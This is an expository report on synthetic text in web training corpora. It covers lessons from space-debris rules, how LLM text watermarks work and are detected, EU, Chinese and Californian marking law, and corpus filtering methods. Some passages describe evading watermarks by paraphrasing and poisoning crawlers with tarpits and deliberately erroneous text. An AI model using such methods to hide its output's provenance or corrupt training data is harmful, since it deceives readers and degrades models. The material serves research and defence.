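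A five-year limit would help, and meeting it looks feasible for many satellites. Shortening the limit from 25 years to five raises the failure rate in the table by only 4 percentage points for payloads between 100 and 1,000 kg, but by about 20 points for those between 10 and 100 kg. In the previous year's report, ESA put the overall difference at around 10 points and took this as a sign that operators could meet stricter rules. Much of the compliance comes from satellites in low orbits, so operators who need to fly higher would have the most to do to meet the stricter limit.

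### Licences and the Dish penalty

The FCC can enforce its debris rules because it controls the licence that anyone under its authority needs to transmit to or from a satellite. It first adopted the rules in 2004 and updated them in 2020, according to the Federal Register (2020). They do not apply to the US government's own satellites.

In July 2026 the FCC replaced much of its licensing process with what it called a "licensing assembly line", to handle applications faster. A company can get a conditional licence before it has finished its debris plan, but it cannot launch or operate the satellites until the FCC has approved the plan, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FCC kept this check even though it wanted to speed up launches.

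A licence also lets the FCC punish an operator after a breach. The satellite broadcaster Dish launched EchoStar-7 into geostationary orbit in 2002. In a plan the FCC approved in 2012, Dish promised to raise the satellite by 300 km at the end of its life, which it expected to do in May 2022. In February 2022 it found that the satellite had too little fuel left. Dish retired it only 122 km above geostationary orbit, still inside the protected zone, which extends 200 km above that orbit.

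The FCC (2023) found that Dish had broken the Communications Act, the commission's rules and its licence. Dish admitted liability, agreed to a compliance plan and paid $150,000. This was the FCC's first enforcement action over space debris, 19 years after it adopted its first debris rules.

The case was unusually easy to prove because Dish's own plan committed it to raising the satellite 300 km, and a satellite's height can be measured. The FCC did not need to show that EchoStar-7 had hit anything or was likely to. The FCC's legal powers remain less certain. *The FCC's authority in regulating orbital debris*, in The Space Review, recounts that the case ended in a negotiated consent decree, so no court had to rule on those powers.

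It is hard to judge from one case how well the penalty deters operators. The sum is small compared with the cost of a large communications satellite, and an operator could earn more by using disposal fuel to keep a satellite in service longer. An admission of liability may worry a company more if it will need further licences from the same regulator.

### What happened when ESA tightened its rules

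In 2023, ESA imposed stricter debris rules on every mission it helps to pay for. The policy applied immediately, even to missions already under construction, and only the agency's director general can grant an exception.

ESA had to phase the policy in. Missions still at an early stage had to meet the new requirements in full, while those past their preliminary design review could keep the agreed design but had to report how far it fell short of those requirements. Letizia, Ventura and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months* that redesigning a nearly finished satellite would have cost too much, and that processing a waiver for each one would have achieved little.

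Of the missions that ESA reviewed in 2024, 59% were closely aligned with the new requirements. ESA was judging plans and designs, mostly for satellites that had not flown, and it included some missions that the requirements did not formally cover. ESA would operate only 48% of the missions itself. For the others, it can require a satellite capable of proper disposal, but it cannot directly monitor what the operator later does.

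The share has not risen since. Letizia, de Courson and colleagues (2026), in *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements*, put it at 57% for all reviews up to January 2026. For some of the new requirements, fewer than half of the satellites at an early enough stage to be formally covered complied. These include the requirements to react promptly to collision warnings and to carry fittings that would let another spacecraft remove a dead satellite.

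ESA itself caused some of the difficulty. It wrote the policy and requirements in eight months but took another 20 months to publish the handbook on how to show compliance. One new requirement was to assess how bright a satellite would look to astronomers. In the early months no project submitted an assessment. Projects said ESA had supplied neither a method nor a tool, although researchers had already published ways to do the calculation. Most projects waited until ESA added a tool to its software. ESA also published scripts for calculating the total risk of collision, which was also unfamiliar to projects, and this made that requirement easier to adopt.

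The same problem could easily arise with synthetic text. If a law limited how much of a website's text could be synthetic before regulators had agreed on a detector and an acceptable error rate, publishers could reasonably say they did not know how to comply.

Small missions had a different problem because many share a rocket with other satellites and have to accept its target orbit, which may be too high for drag to bring them down within five years. Some had nevertheless chosen a suitable orbit before ESA changed its rules. Letizia and colleagues attribute this partly to the FCC's five-year limit, so a US licensing rule seems to have influenced missions elsewhere.

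### Conditions that helped, and whether the web has them

The pattern of success and failure with debris rules points to four conditions that made compliance more likely, though nobody has run an experiment in which only some operators were subject to the rules.

Some debris rules set a measurable duty. Engineers can design for "within 25 years" or "300 km higher", and regulators can check compliance, but the UN's phrase "long-term presence" gives them no number to use. A rule for web publishing could also set a number, such as a maximum share of AI-written text on a site, but detector errors would make it uncertain whether sites near the limit comply.

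It also helps if outsiders can check compliance without the polluter's cooperation, as ESA does with tracking data. This is only partly possible on the web. Pew and the Visokay team estimated totals without publishers' help, but detectors still provide only weak evidence of whether a particular page is AI-written or which model wrote it.

Licensing matters most when an operator would rather not comply, because a government can insist on a disposal plan before granting permission. But almost anyone can publish a web page without permission. Companies that supply models, host sites or run search engines could impose their own conditions, but each covers only part of the web.

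Low cost to the operator may explain more of the compliance record than any other condition. Operators comply most readily when a constellation already flies low or when venting a tank at the end of a mission costs little. They comply least with heavy satellites in high orbits, where disposal takes a lot of fuel or has to be designed in from the start. A limit on synthetic text would not meet this condition, because a site that had replaced its writers with a model would have to start paying people again. A duty to label such text would cost much less, which is one reason lawmakers have begun with marking.

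## Marking text at the source

A provenance mark is any signal, attached to content or hidden in it, that shows where the content came from. A watermark is a provenance mark hidden in the choice of words. Marking takes a model developer little work, because the model can add the mark as it generates text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives keeping synthetic text out of future training data as one reason for watermarking. Lawmakers who now require marks mainly want to inform readers, so the marks they require might not help with filtering training data.

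### How a watermark works

A language model often has several words to choose from that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, a program uses these choices by repeating four steps for each word:

1. It combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
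2. It uses that number to sort the model's whole vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words.
3. It slightly raises the model's scores for the favoured words.
4. It picks the next word using the adjusted scores.

The sorting changes with every word, so "grey" may be on the favoured list in one sentence and off it in the next. The adjustment matters only when several words are similarly likely. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whether or not the name is on the favoured list.

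A detector with the same key recreates each list and counts how many words in the text were on the favoured one. It does not need the model. Someone writing without the key will hit favoured words only by chance, at a rate equal to γ, the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list. If a text has T words and G of them are favoured, the test score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured words exceeds the count expected by chance. In a text of 200 words with γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or 4.2. About one human text in 90,000 would score that high. If editing removes half the excess, leaving 115 favoured words, z falls to 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, so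 the detector would flag the original text but not the edited one.

Length affects z as much as editing does. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in the original text, z is 2.1 for 50 words and 8.5 for 800. The edited text would need to be four times as long for z to return to 4.2.

Repetition can mislead the detector. If "Obama" happens to be a favoured word after "Barack", and a human article repeats the name many times, the detector will count a favoured word each time. Counting each pair of words only once avoids this.

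Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested 200-token passages from a small Meta model. The passages contained about 160 favoured tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. Most of the missed passages were ones where the model had few likely tokens to choose from, often because it was reproducing human text it had memorised.

### SynthID-Text and its live trial

Raising the scores of favoured words makes the model choose them more often than it otherwise would, which can slightly reduce quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in Nature in 2024, can avoid this. It draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, every candidate gets a score of 0 or 1 based on the key and the few preceding words. The candidate with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. The detector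 recalculates these scores for the words in a text and averages them, getting about 0.5 for unmarked text and a higher figure for marked text.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, set out how strong this signal is after one round. If C is the probability that two draws from the model give the same word, then:

probability that the winner scores 1 = 1/2 + (1 − C) / 4

When both draws give the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because only one of the two words needs to score 1. If ten words are equally likely, the chance that both draws match, C, is 0.1, and the winner has a 72.5% chance of scoring 1. With two equally likely words that chance is 62.5%, and with only one possible word it is 50%, the same as for human text. Factual passages and computer code often leave few likely choices for the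 next word, so they carry a weak mark.

Google tested the method on live traffic by adding the watermark to some responses from its Gemini chatbot. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate study, human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. It also used a setting that by design preserves the quality of each response. The ratings don't measure how often a detector could find the mark after someone had put the text on a website.

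Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection using Google's published code on two openly available models from Google and Meta. Set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did barely better than chance. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct answers by 3 percentage points for one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

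These detection rates are far below the 98.4% in the earlier test, even though that test used a much stricter threshold. This is probably partly because the earlier method changes the model's probabilities and so leaves a stronger mark. The two tests also used different models, and Nemecek and colleagues did not use Google's trained detector, which might do better. Even so, a hidden mark is not necessarily easier to find than the ordinary traces of machine writing. In Visokay and colleagues' study, which used different texts, Open Pangram caught about 72% of the English test texts without needing a key.

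### Who has deployed watermarks

Google has watermarked text in Gemini since 2024. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided that year not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI worried that people could get around the watermark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and that detection would most affect non-native speakers who rely on AI for help with writing.

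Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text worldwide and that users would not be able to switch it off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that was supposed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before August. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably under some settings.

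### What watermarks cannot do

Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in a short text because it contains too few of the model's choices. Rewriting replaces those choices with someone else's, and heavy paraphrasing or translation can leave too little of the watermark to detect. Delbianco and colleagues add that no watermark can withstand every determined attacker without harming the quality of the text. That is a theoretical result about the worst case, and many people who publish synthetic text have no reason to hide it. For example, a plumber who uses a chatbot to write a website will probably paste in the text unchanged.

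Openly released models are a larger gap. A company that runs its own model can apply a watermark to every response. But once others download the model, they control the software that picks the words, so the company cannot make them keep the watermark on.

A mark also shows only that a model handled the text. If someone writes a press release and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the result carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that even a clean-up could leave a watermark in their documents. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. Someone building a corpus may want to keep a translation whose facts and arguments came from a person, but the watermark cannot distinguish it from a page that Claude invented.

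### Metadata and visible labels

Developers can also record a file's origin in its metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. Many use Content Credentials, a signed note in an open format called C2PA that any compatible tool can read. Developers can also add a visible label, which is a notice to the reader. Metadata and visible labels are easier to read than a watermark but also easier to lose.

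| Mark | Where it is | What happens when someone pastes the text into a web page | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | In the choice of words | It stays, but editing weakens it | Whoever has the key or access to a detector |
| Metadata | In the file | It disappears | Anyone with a compatible tool |
| Visible label | Next to the text or in it | It disappears unless the person copies it too | Anyone |

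A web page could carry a machine-readable label, which a crawler could read with almost no computation and without a key. But the site owner would have to add the label, and may have little reason to tell search engines and AI developers that a model wrote the page.

### European law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The companies' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the type of content. The rule exempts standard editing that does not substantially change what the user supplied.

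The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed in July, gave older systems until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), so the duty now covers both. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the duty into more specific commitments. Companies that sign it must mark most content with both metadata and a watermark. Plain text that isn't in a file can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. In simulations by Delbianco and colleagues, a text of about that length could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. A company can therefore meet the commitment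 with watermarks that often can't be read in practice.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show regulators that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list. The section for businesses that use AI has 192 signatories, some of which also signed the section for providers.

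Those businesses have a separate, much narrower duty to visibly label synthetic text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A page advertising a roofing contractor, typical of the sites where synthetic text has grown most, would rarely need a label.

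### Chinese and Californian law

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and go further for text. Providers must visibly label synthetic text that could confuse the public, and must record its origin in file metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also require online platforms to check the metadata of what users upload and warn readers about content that appears to be synthetic. Checking on platforms is useful because they handle so much of what people publish. But pasted text doesn't carry the file's metadata, so the platform must rely on the user's honesty or on a detector.

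California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU duty. It requires large providers to mark synthetic images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks.

*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor China requires companies to test how well detection works in different languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite research on 11 languages that found watermarks easier to detect in some than in others. Uneven detection would leave more synthetic text in the corpora of some languages, possibly smaller languages where clean text is already scarce.

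### What outside auditors have found

Few people outside the companies have checked whether text carries the marks. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) includes an audit of a commercial system that writes 3,500 marketing items a day. The system's documentation described it as generative, but the items had no machine-readable mark, which the auditors counted as a breach of Article 50(2). One system is weak evidence about the market, and if this one was on sale before August, it would have had until December to comply.

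Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested without a key whether Claude's text carries a watermark. A watermark with a fixed key always pushes the model towards the same next words after the same few preceding words. Desyatirikov therefore had Claude write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits, changing only the last digit between versions. If the choice of fruit depended consistently on that digit, a watermark could be the cause.

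For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, the share of answers naming one fruit varied by 57 percentage points across the digits. For two Claude models not yet on the list, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. The share varied by 59 points for an openly available model with no watermark, so variation this large can occur without one.

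A second round in November, after Anthropic had added both comparison models to its list, was more informative. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points instead of 12, and its preferences across the digits closely matched Fable's, which is hard to explain unless the two models share a key. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift, and Desyatirikov could not establish why.

An audit that takes this much ingenuity to reach a probable answer is a poor basis for enforcement, whereas ESA needs only tracking data to check disposal. Desyatirikov did not have access to Anthropic's detector, which could have shown directly whether the responses carried the mark. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies should give outsiders matched samples with and without the watermark, a detector that reports a score, and details of the settings in use. They also want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage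 their keys. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot identify a user, but a company could give each customer a different key without anyone outside being able to tell.

### Who can check billions of pages

The introduction to the Code's section for providers gives misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as reasons for marking. It does not mention training data, and the rules on detectors reflect this. Providers must normally offer the public a free detector, but they may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results are less reliable. The examples of such experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, but not AI developers who want to clean a corpus.

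Anthropic's detector is in private preview for such groups and for selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A rival developer would have no clear right to use it. Anthropic can use its key to find Claude's text in a crawl, and Google can do the same for Gemini. Each company can therefore stop its models from learning from their own output, but not from the output of other companies' models. Smaller developers without a widely used chatbot gain almost nothing from their own keys.

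Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A detector only has to recalculate lists or scores, so it needs much less of it than a language model does. At 1,000 pages a second, it would check a billion pages in about 12 days. But every provider has its own key, so a crawler would have to run each page through every provider's detector. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the Code's signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which should make this easier for those who have access.

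False positives also add up across detectors. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human pages, and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 18% of human pages. With the stricter threshold of z = 4, the total would be only about 0.06%, but the detectors would miss more marked pages. A corpus builder can tolerate more false positives than a teacher or an employer can, because nobody is accused when a page is discarded, but 18% of human writing would still be a large loss.

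The largest limit of marking is that it does not cover text already published. Most synthetic pages now online date from before the new duty and have no watermark. The earlier example of the stock's growth shows how slowly this would change. Suppose 23.6% of pages are synthetic, new pages replace a quarter of the old ones over a year, half of the new pages are synthetic, and all of those new synthetic pages carry a mark. After a year, 30.2% of pages would be synthetic, with 17.7 points unmarked and 12.5 points marked. If detectors found 56% of the marked pages, a developer could remove 7% of the corpus, which would lower the synthetic share of what remained from about 30% to 25%.

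That case is optimistic because it assumes every provider complies and nobody uses an unmarked open model. The benefit would grow as older pages disappeared, but for the next few years watermarks could only supplement other ways of filtering a corpus.

An archive such as Common Crawl could make the marks more useful by running the detectors once and publishing the results alongside each page. Twenty providers would then each need one agreement with the archive instead of separate agreements with every developer. But people who wanted to evade detection could use the published results to learn which pages had escaped it. The archive could reduce that risk by sharing the results only with developers who agreed to keep them private.

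### A yearly compliance report for text

Judging by ESA's debris reports, a similar report on marking would have to include the measures in the table. The first measures cover what providers do, and the later ones cover what an outsider can observe on the web.

| Measure for text | Source of the data | Nearest measure for debris |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each provider's output that carries a mark, by length and type of text | Providers' records, checked by auditors | Share of missions designed to meet the disposal rules |
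| Share of marked texts that detectors find, by language and length, before and after ordinary editing | Tests on a shared set of texts | Share of disposal attempts that succeed |
| Share of synthetic web pages with a readable mark | Yearly sample of the web | Share of retired satellites that leave orbit on time |
| Number of organisations with access to detectors, and number of pages they checked | Providers' records | None |

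The share of synthetic web pages with a readable mark matters most for training data. To estimate it, researchers would work out how many pages in a random sample are synthetic, as Visokay and colleagues did, then run the providers' detectors on the same pages. If about 2,360 of 10,000 pages were synthetic and the detectors correctly found marks on 500, the readable share would be about 21%.

A low share could have several causes, such as providers that ignore the rules, publishers who use open models, or heavy editing. Separate figures for pages published after 2 December 2026 would remove the effect of older text. The providers' records and the shared tests would help separate the remaining causes, except for open models, whose output nobody records centrally.

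Experience with debris also suggests how the report should present its findings. Some satellite operators would have flown low even without a rule, and Google was likewise marking text before the law required it, so the report should compare each provider with its own earlier practice. It should count words as well as documents, because documents vary in length as satellites vary in mass. It could also name those responsible, which ESA's reports do not do, because a watermark identifies the company whose model handled the text.

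The detectors should also be able to return "inconclusive". Delbianco and colleagues propose a test with separate limits on how often it finds a mark that is not there and how often it rules out one that is. Texts that fit neither verdict go into a third group. That group could be large for passages of around 200 tokens, and regulators could tell from its size whether the Code's minimum length is realistic.

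Regulators would need to settle these methods before the first report, or providers would have to wait for instructions, as ESA's missions did. Article 50 is already in force, but Nemecek and colleagues found no agreed way to test text watermarks. Existing benchmarks use different text lengths, types of editing and false-positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another.

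## Filtering and curating training data

Marks will identify only a small part of the web's synthetic text for several years, so developers who want to avoid the rest have to recognise it during curation. Developers already discard most of what they crawl at this stage, for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. A detector only has to find the synthetic text that remains.

### From crawl to corpus

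Companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. One well-documented exception is FineWeb, a free English corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They tested each step by training small models that were identical except for their data and comparing the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

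| Step | What it does | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Strips menus and other standard matter from the page's code | Not reported |
| Language filter and first quality rules | Drop adult sites, pages unlikely to be English, and pages with odd lengths or much repetition | 36 trillion |
| Duplicate removal | Keeps one page from each group of near-copies | 20 trillion |
| Further quality rules | Drop pages with placeholder text, little punctuation, repeated lines or mostly very short lines | 15 trillion |
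| Classifier scoring | Keeps pages that look educational, for a smaller corpus called FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion |

The quality rules are simple thresholds. One drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and another drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together with a third rule on repeated lines, they removed about 22% of tokens in a test and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

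To find near-copies, a program breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If s is the share of the two pages' sequences that appear in both, then:

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share three-quarters of their sequences match 77% of the time, and pages that share half match only 5% of the time.

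Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, which hardly improved their models. In one 2013 snapshot, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine-tenths they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. So they removed duplicates only within each snapshot instead. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus many times, which happens to give older, human-written pages extra weight.

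For FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama 3 scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team trained a small classifier to imitate those scores. Training a model only on pages that scored 3 or more raised its accuracy from 33% to 37% on a broad test of knowledge and from 46% to 57% on a set of science questions.

### What the usual steps miss

None of these steps checks whether a person or a machine wrote a page. The rules target broken layout, but a language model usually writes complete, punctuated sentences. Duplicate removal can catch one machine-written article posted at many addresses, but not a hundred articles that make the same points in different words.

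In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such steps on plainly worthless text. Some website owners who object to AI crawlers install a tarpit, a program that traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit, Nepenthes, writes its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in some source text. A Markov chain is far simpler than a modern language model, and its sentences make no sense as a whole.

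Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from one Nepenthes maze in the first half of 2026. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines of three corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and ran the maze's archived pages through each. FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the pages, C4's 6.1% and DCLM's 5.9%.

They also searched the released FineWeb corpus, which by then included crawls from 2025. Two of those crawls had captured 36 pages from the maze, and one of the 36 was in the corpus, about the number expected from a 3% survival rate. That page contains the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence.

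The pipelines removed most of the maze because of its format. When Zhang and colleagues put Markov text into the page layout of a different tarpit, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. Without the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% passed.

Quality classifiers may favour machine-made text. A service called Poison Fountain feeds crawlers fluent text with deliberate errors, much of it in the style of technical documentation. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Some older pipelines also keep pages with low perplexity, which the Binoculars detector treats as a sign of machine writing.

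These tests used nonsense and sabotage, which make up a tiny part of the synthetic web. Ordinary articles from current models are better formed than Nepenthes pages, so the usual filtering steps probably remove an even smaller share of them.

Deliberate filtering for synthetic text seems rare in open corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model and its data, describes cutting 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion. Rules on features such as layout and repetition removed 76% of the total, and an English filter removed another 2.5%. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text with extra filters for badly scanned pages, and *FineWeb2* (2025) adjusts some of FineWeb's thresholds for each language. The main web filters in all three target much the same things as FineWeb's. *SynthSentry* (2026) instead proposes scoring a whole corpus for contamination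 before training.

One reason for the lack of filtering may be that early evidence of harm was weak. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account of the project, describes a comparison of old and new crawls similar to the one suggested earlier. The team trained two small models on each of the 96 snapshots. Phrases that ChatGPT overuses became much more common in crawls after early 2023, but models trained on the newest crawls performed well. Those crawls dated from early 2024 at the latest, when synthetic text was far rarer, and the benchmarks could not show whether the models had lost rare material. Hugging Face also cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

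Filtering may matter less for very large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, training on raw Common Crawl would beat training on text from any of the filters it tested. This could take as many as 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the paper predicts that filtering will remain important where computing power is limited. Its tests used pages from before 2023, which contain little synthetic text, so they do not show that contamination is harmless to large models.

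### Filtering a million pages

A developer who does want to remove synthetic text can run a detector on every page. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages, of which 240,000 are synthetic. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would remove 216,000 synthetic pages and 7,600 human ones. The remaining 776,400 pages would include 24,000 synthetic ones, or 3.1%. If p is the synthetic share before filtering:

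share after filtering = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

The last row of the table uses the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Human pages discarded | Synthetic pages left | Synthetic share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 7,600 | 24,000 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 1% | 7,600 | 96,000 | 11.3% |
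| 72% | 4.5% | 34,200 | 67,200 | 8.5% |

Even the detector that misses 40% of synthetic pages cuts their share by more than half, from 24% to 11.3%. In the regression theory described earlier, the lowest error a model can reach rises with the square of the synthetic share, so this cut would lower that error by 78%. Cutting the share to 3.1% would lower it by 98%. These estimates assume that the synthetic pages a detector misses are typical of all synthetic pages, but they are probably the ones that read most like human writing.

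A loss of 7,600 human pages is small next to the 85% of documents that Olmo 3's pipeline discards, but the losses fall unevenly. If 2% of the human pages came from a group whose writing the detector wrongly flags 20% of the time, that group would lose 3,040 of its 15,200 pages. That would be 40% of all the human pages lost, even though the overall false-positive rate was still 1%.

Real detectors are uneven in this way, as Open Pangram's errors on mixed-language pages showed. Visokay and colleagues also found that Open Pangram made more false positives than Binoculars on .com sites and fewer on .gov and .edu sites, so a developer's choice of detector affects which human writing is left out of the corpus. *SynthSentry* describes plans for separate false-positive checks on legal, clinical and programming text, which is naturally repetitive and can look machine-made. Detectors can also mistake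 famous texts for machine writing, because a model can easily predict a passage it has memorised, and one detector-based system flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

The usual quality filters have biases. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, largely because it requires most words to contain a letter. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English than one trained on FineWeb.

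Research on model collapse suggests that models lose rare material first. A filter that discards unusual human writing could therefore cause some of the loss it was meant to prevent. A developer can check for this by running the filter's detector on pre-2022 pages in each language and type of writing, and can then set a separate threshold for each. This would limit how much human writing is lost from any one group, but it would let through more synthetic text in the groups the detector handles badly.

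### Judging whole sites

Errors on single pages matter less if a developer judges several pages from the same site together. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, describe a system that looks for sites whose informational text is mostly machine-written. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the main text from a site's pages and drops pages that are too short, badly formed or largely copied from other pages on the site.
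2. It takes 15 of the remaining pages and scores each with Binoculars.
3. It summarises the spread of the 15 scores in nine numbers, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.
4. A simple classifier labels the site from those nine numbers.

He and Govindan trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and on 1,172 copies of such sites in which language models had rewritten the main text from a short description. In nine of ten trials, the system wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, those limits rose to 0.70% and 15.2%. Of 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished, the system flagged at most three in each trial.

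This accuracy did not last. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the detection system missed all 67 new sites the researchers made with the tool. It also missed every test site written by several recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The system combines 15 scores, but this does not help if the detector rates every page as human.

When He and Govindan replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, their system caught all the new Wix sites. Binoculars cost about $300 to check 100,000 sites, or 1.5 million pages, while Pangram would have cost more than $100,000 to check the same pages. At those rates, checking a billion pages would cost about $200,000 with Binoculars and at least $67 million with Pangram. Checking only 15 pages per site lowers the cost, especially for sites with thousands of pages.

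Judging whole sites has other drawbacks. Only about a third of the Common Crawl sites in the study had 15 usable pages, and small sites, where synthetic text has grown most, are the most likely to fall short. A single label also fits a site poorly if its owner switched to AI partway through. Of 34,172 sites with several pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had later pages that scored clearly closer to machine writing, compared with about 1% when the dates were shuffled. A developer who blocked such a site completely would lose its older human-written pages, so a blocklist should record when each site changed.

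Site-level evidence can also reveal groups of sites with one owner. Eighteen sites in the study shared an advertising account. They had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site's posts appeared under the name of a single invented author. A developer could drop all 18 after identifying a few of them.

### Weighting sites and choosing what to crawl

Since synthetic text is less common on well-linked sites, a developer might give those sites more weight. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested the broader idea of selecting pages by a site's position in the link network. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections and averaged the scores on 23 tasks. The measure that worked best was betweenness, which is high when a site lies on many of the shortest paths between other sites.

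Random selection scored 39.8%. An even mix of pages from the most central and most peripheral sites scored 41.4%, better than either group alone. Selecting by a quality classifier scored 42.3%, and combining it with the even mix scored 43.8%. On factual questions, peripheral sites alone scored higher than random selection and central ones scored slightly lower, probably because small sites hold specialised facts that big ones lack.

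Dropping the periphery would therefore remove useful knowledge along with synthetic text. The even mix helped, but it would reduce contamination only slightly. If a developer took half the pages from the best-linked tier in Visokay and colleagues' study and half from the least-linked, about 20% would still be synthetic, compared with 24% of the web overall. Badoni and colleagues used pages from before 2023, and small sites may be less valuable as training data now that more than a quarter of their pages are synthetic. Someone would need to repeat the experiment on a recent crawl to find out.

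Crawlers could also skip some synthetic pages. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, studied how a crawler should divide its effort among hosts, which are individual websites or named sections of them. Ostendorff found that about half the variation in pages' quality scores lay between hosts and half within them, so a few pages from a host indicate a fair amount about the quality of the rest.

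In a simulation, the crawler fetched three pages from each host, scored them, and then fully crawled the hosts whose samples scored highest. It collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that covered every host to the same shallow depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew. Ranking hosts by their place in the link network was much less effective, and for one classifier it was worse than choosing at random.

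Those scores measured quality as existing classifiers define it, so a crawler that followed them might collect more synthetic text. The crawler could use a detector's score instead, although Ostendorff did not test this. DeGenTWeb's error rates fell steeply as the sample grew to about five pages per site, so a small sample might be enough to decide which sites to examine further.

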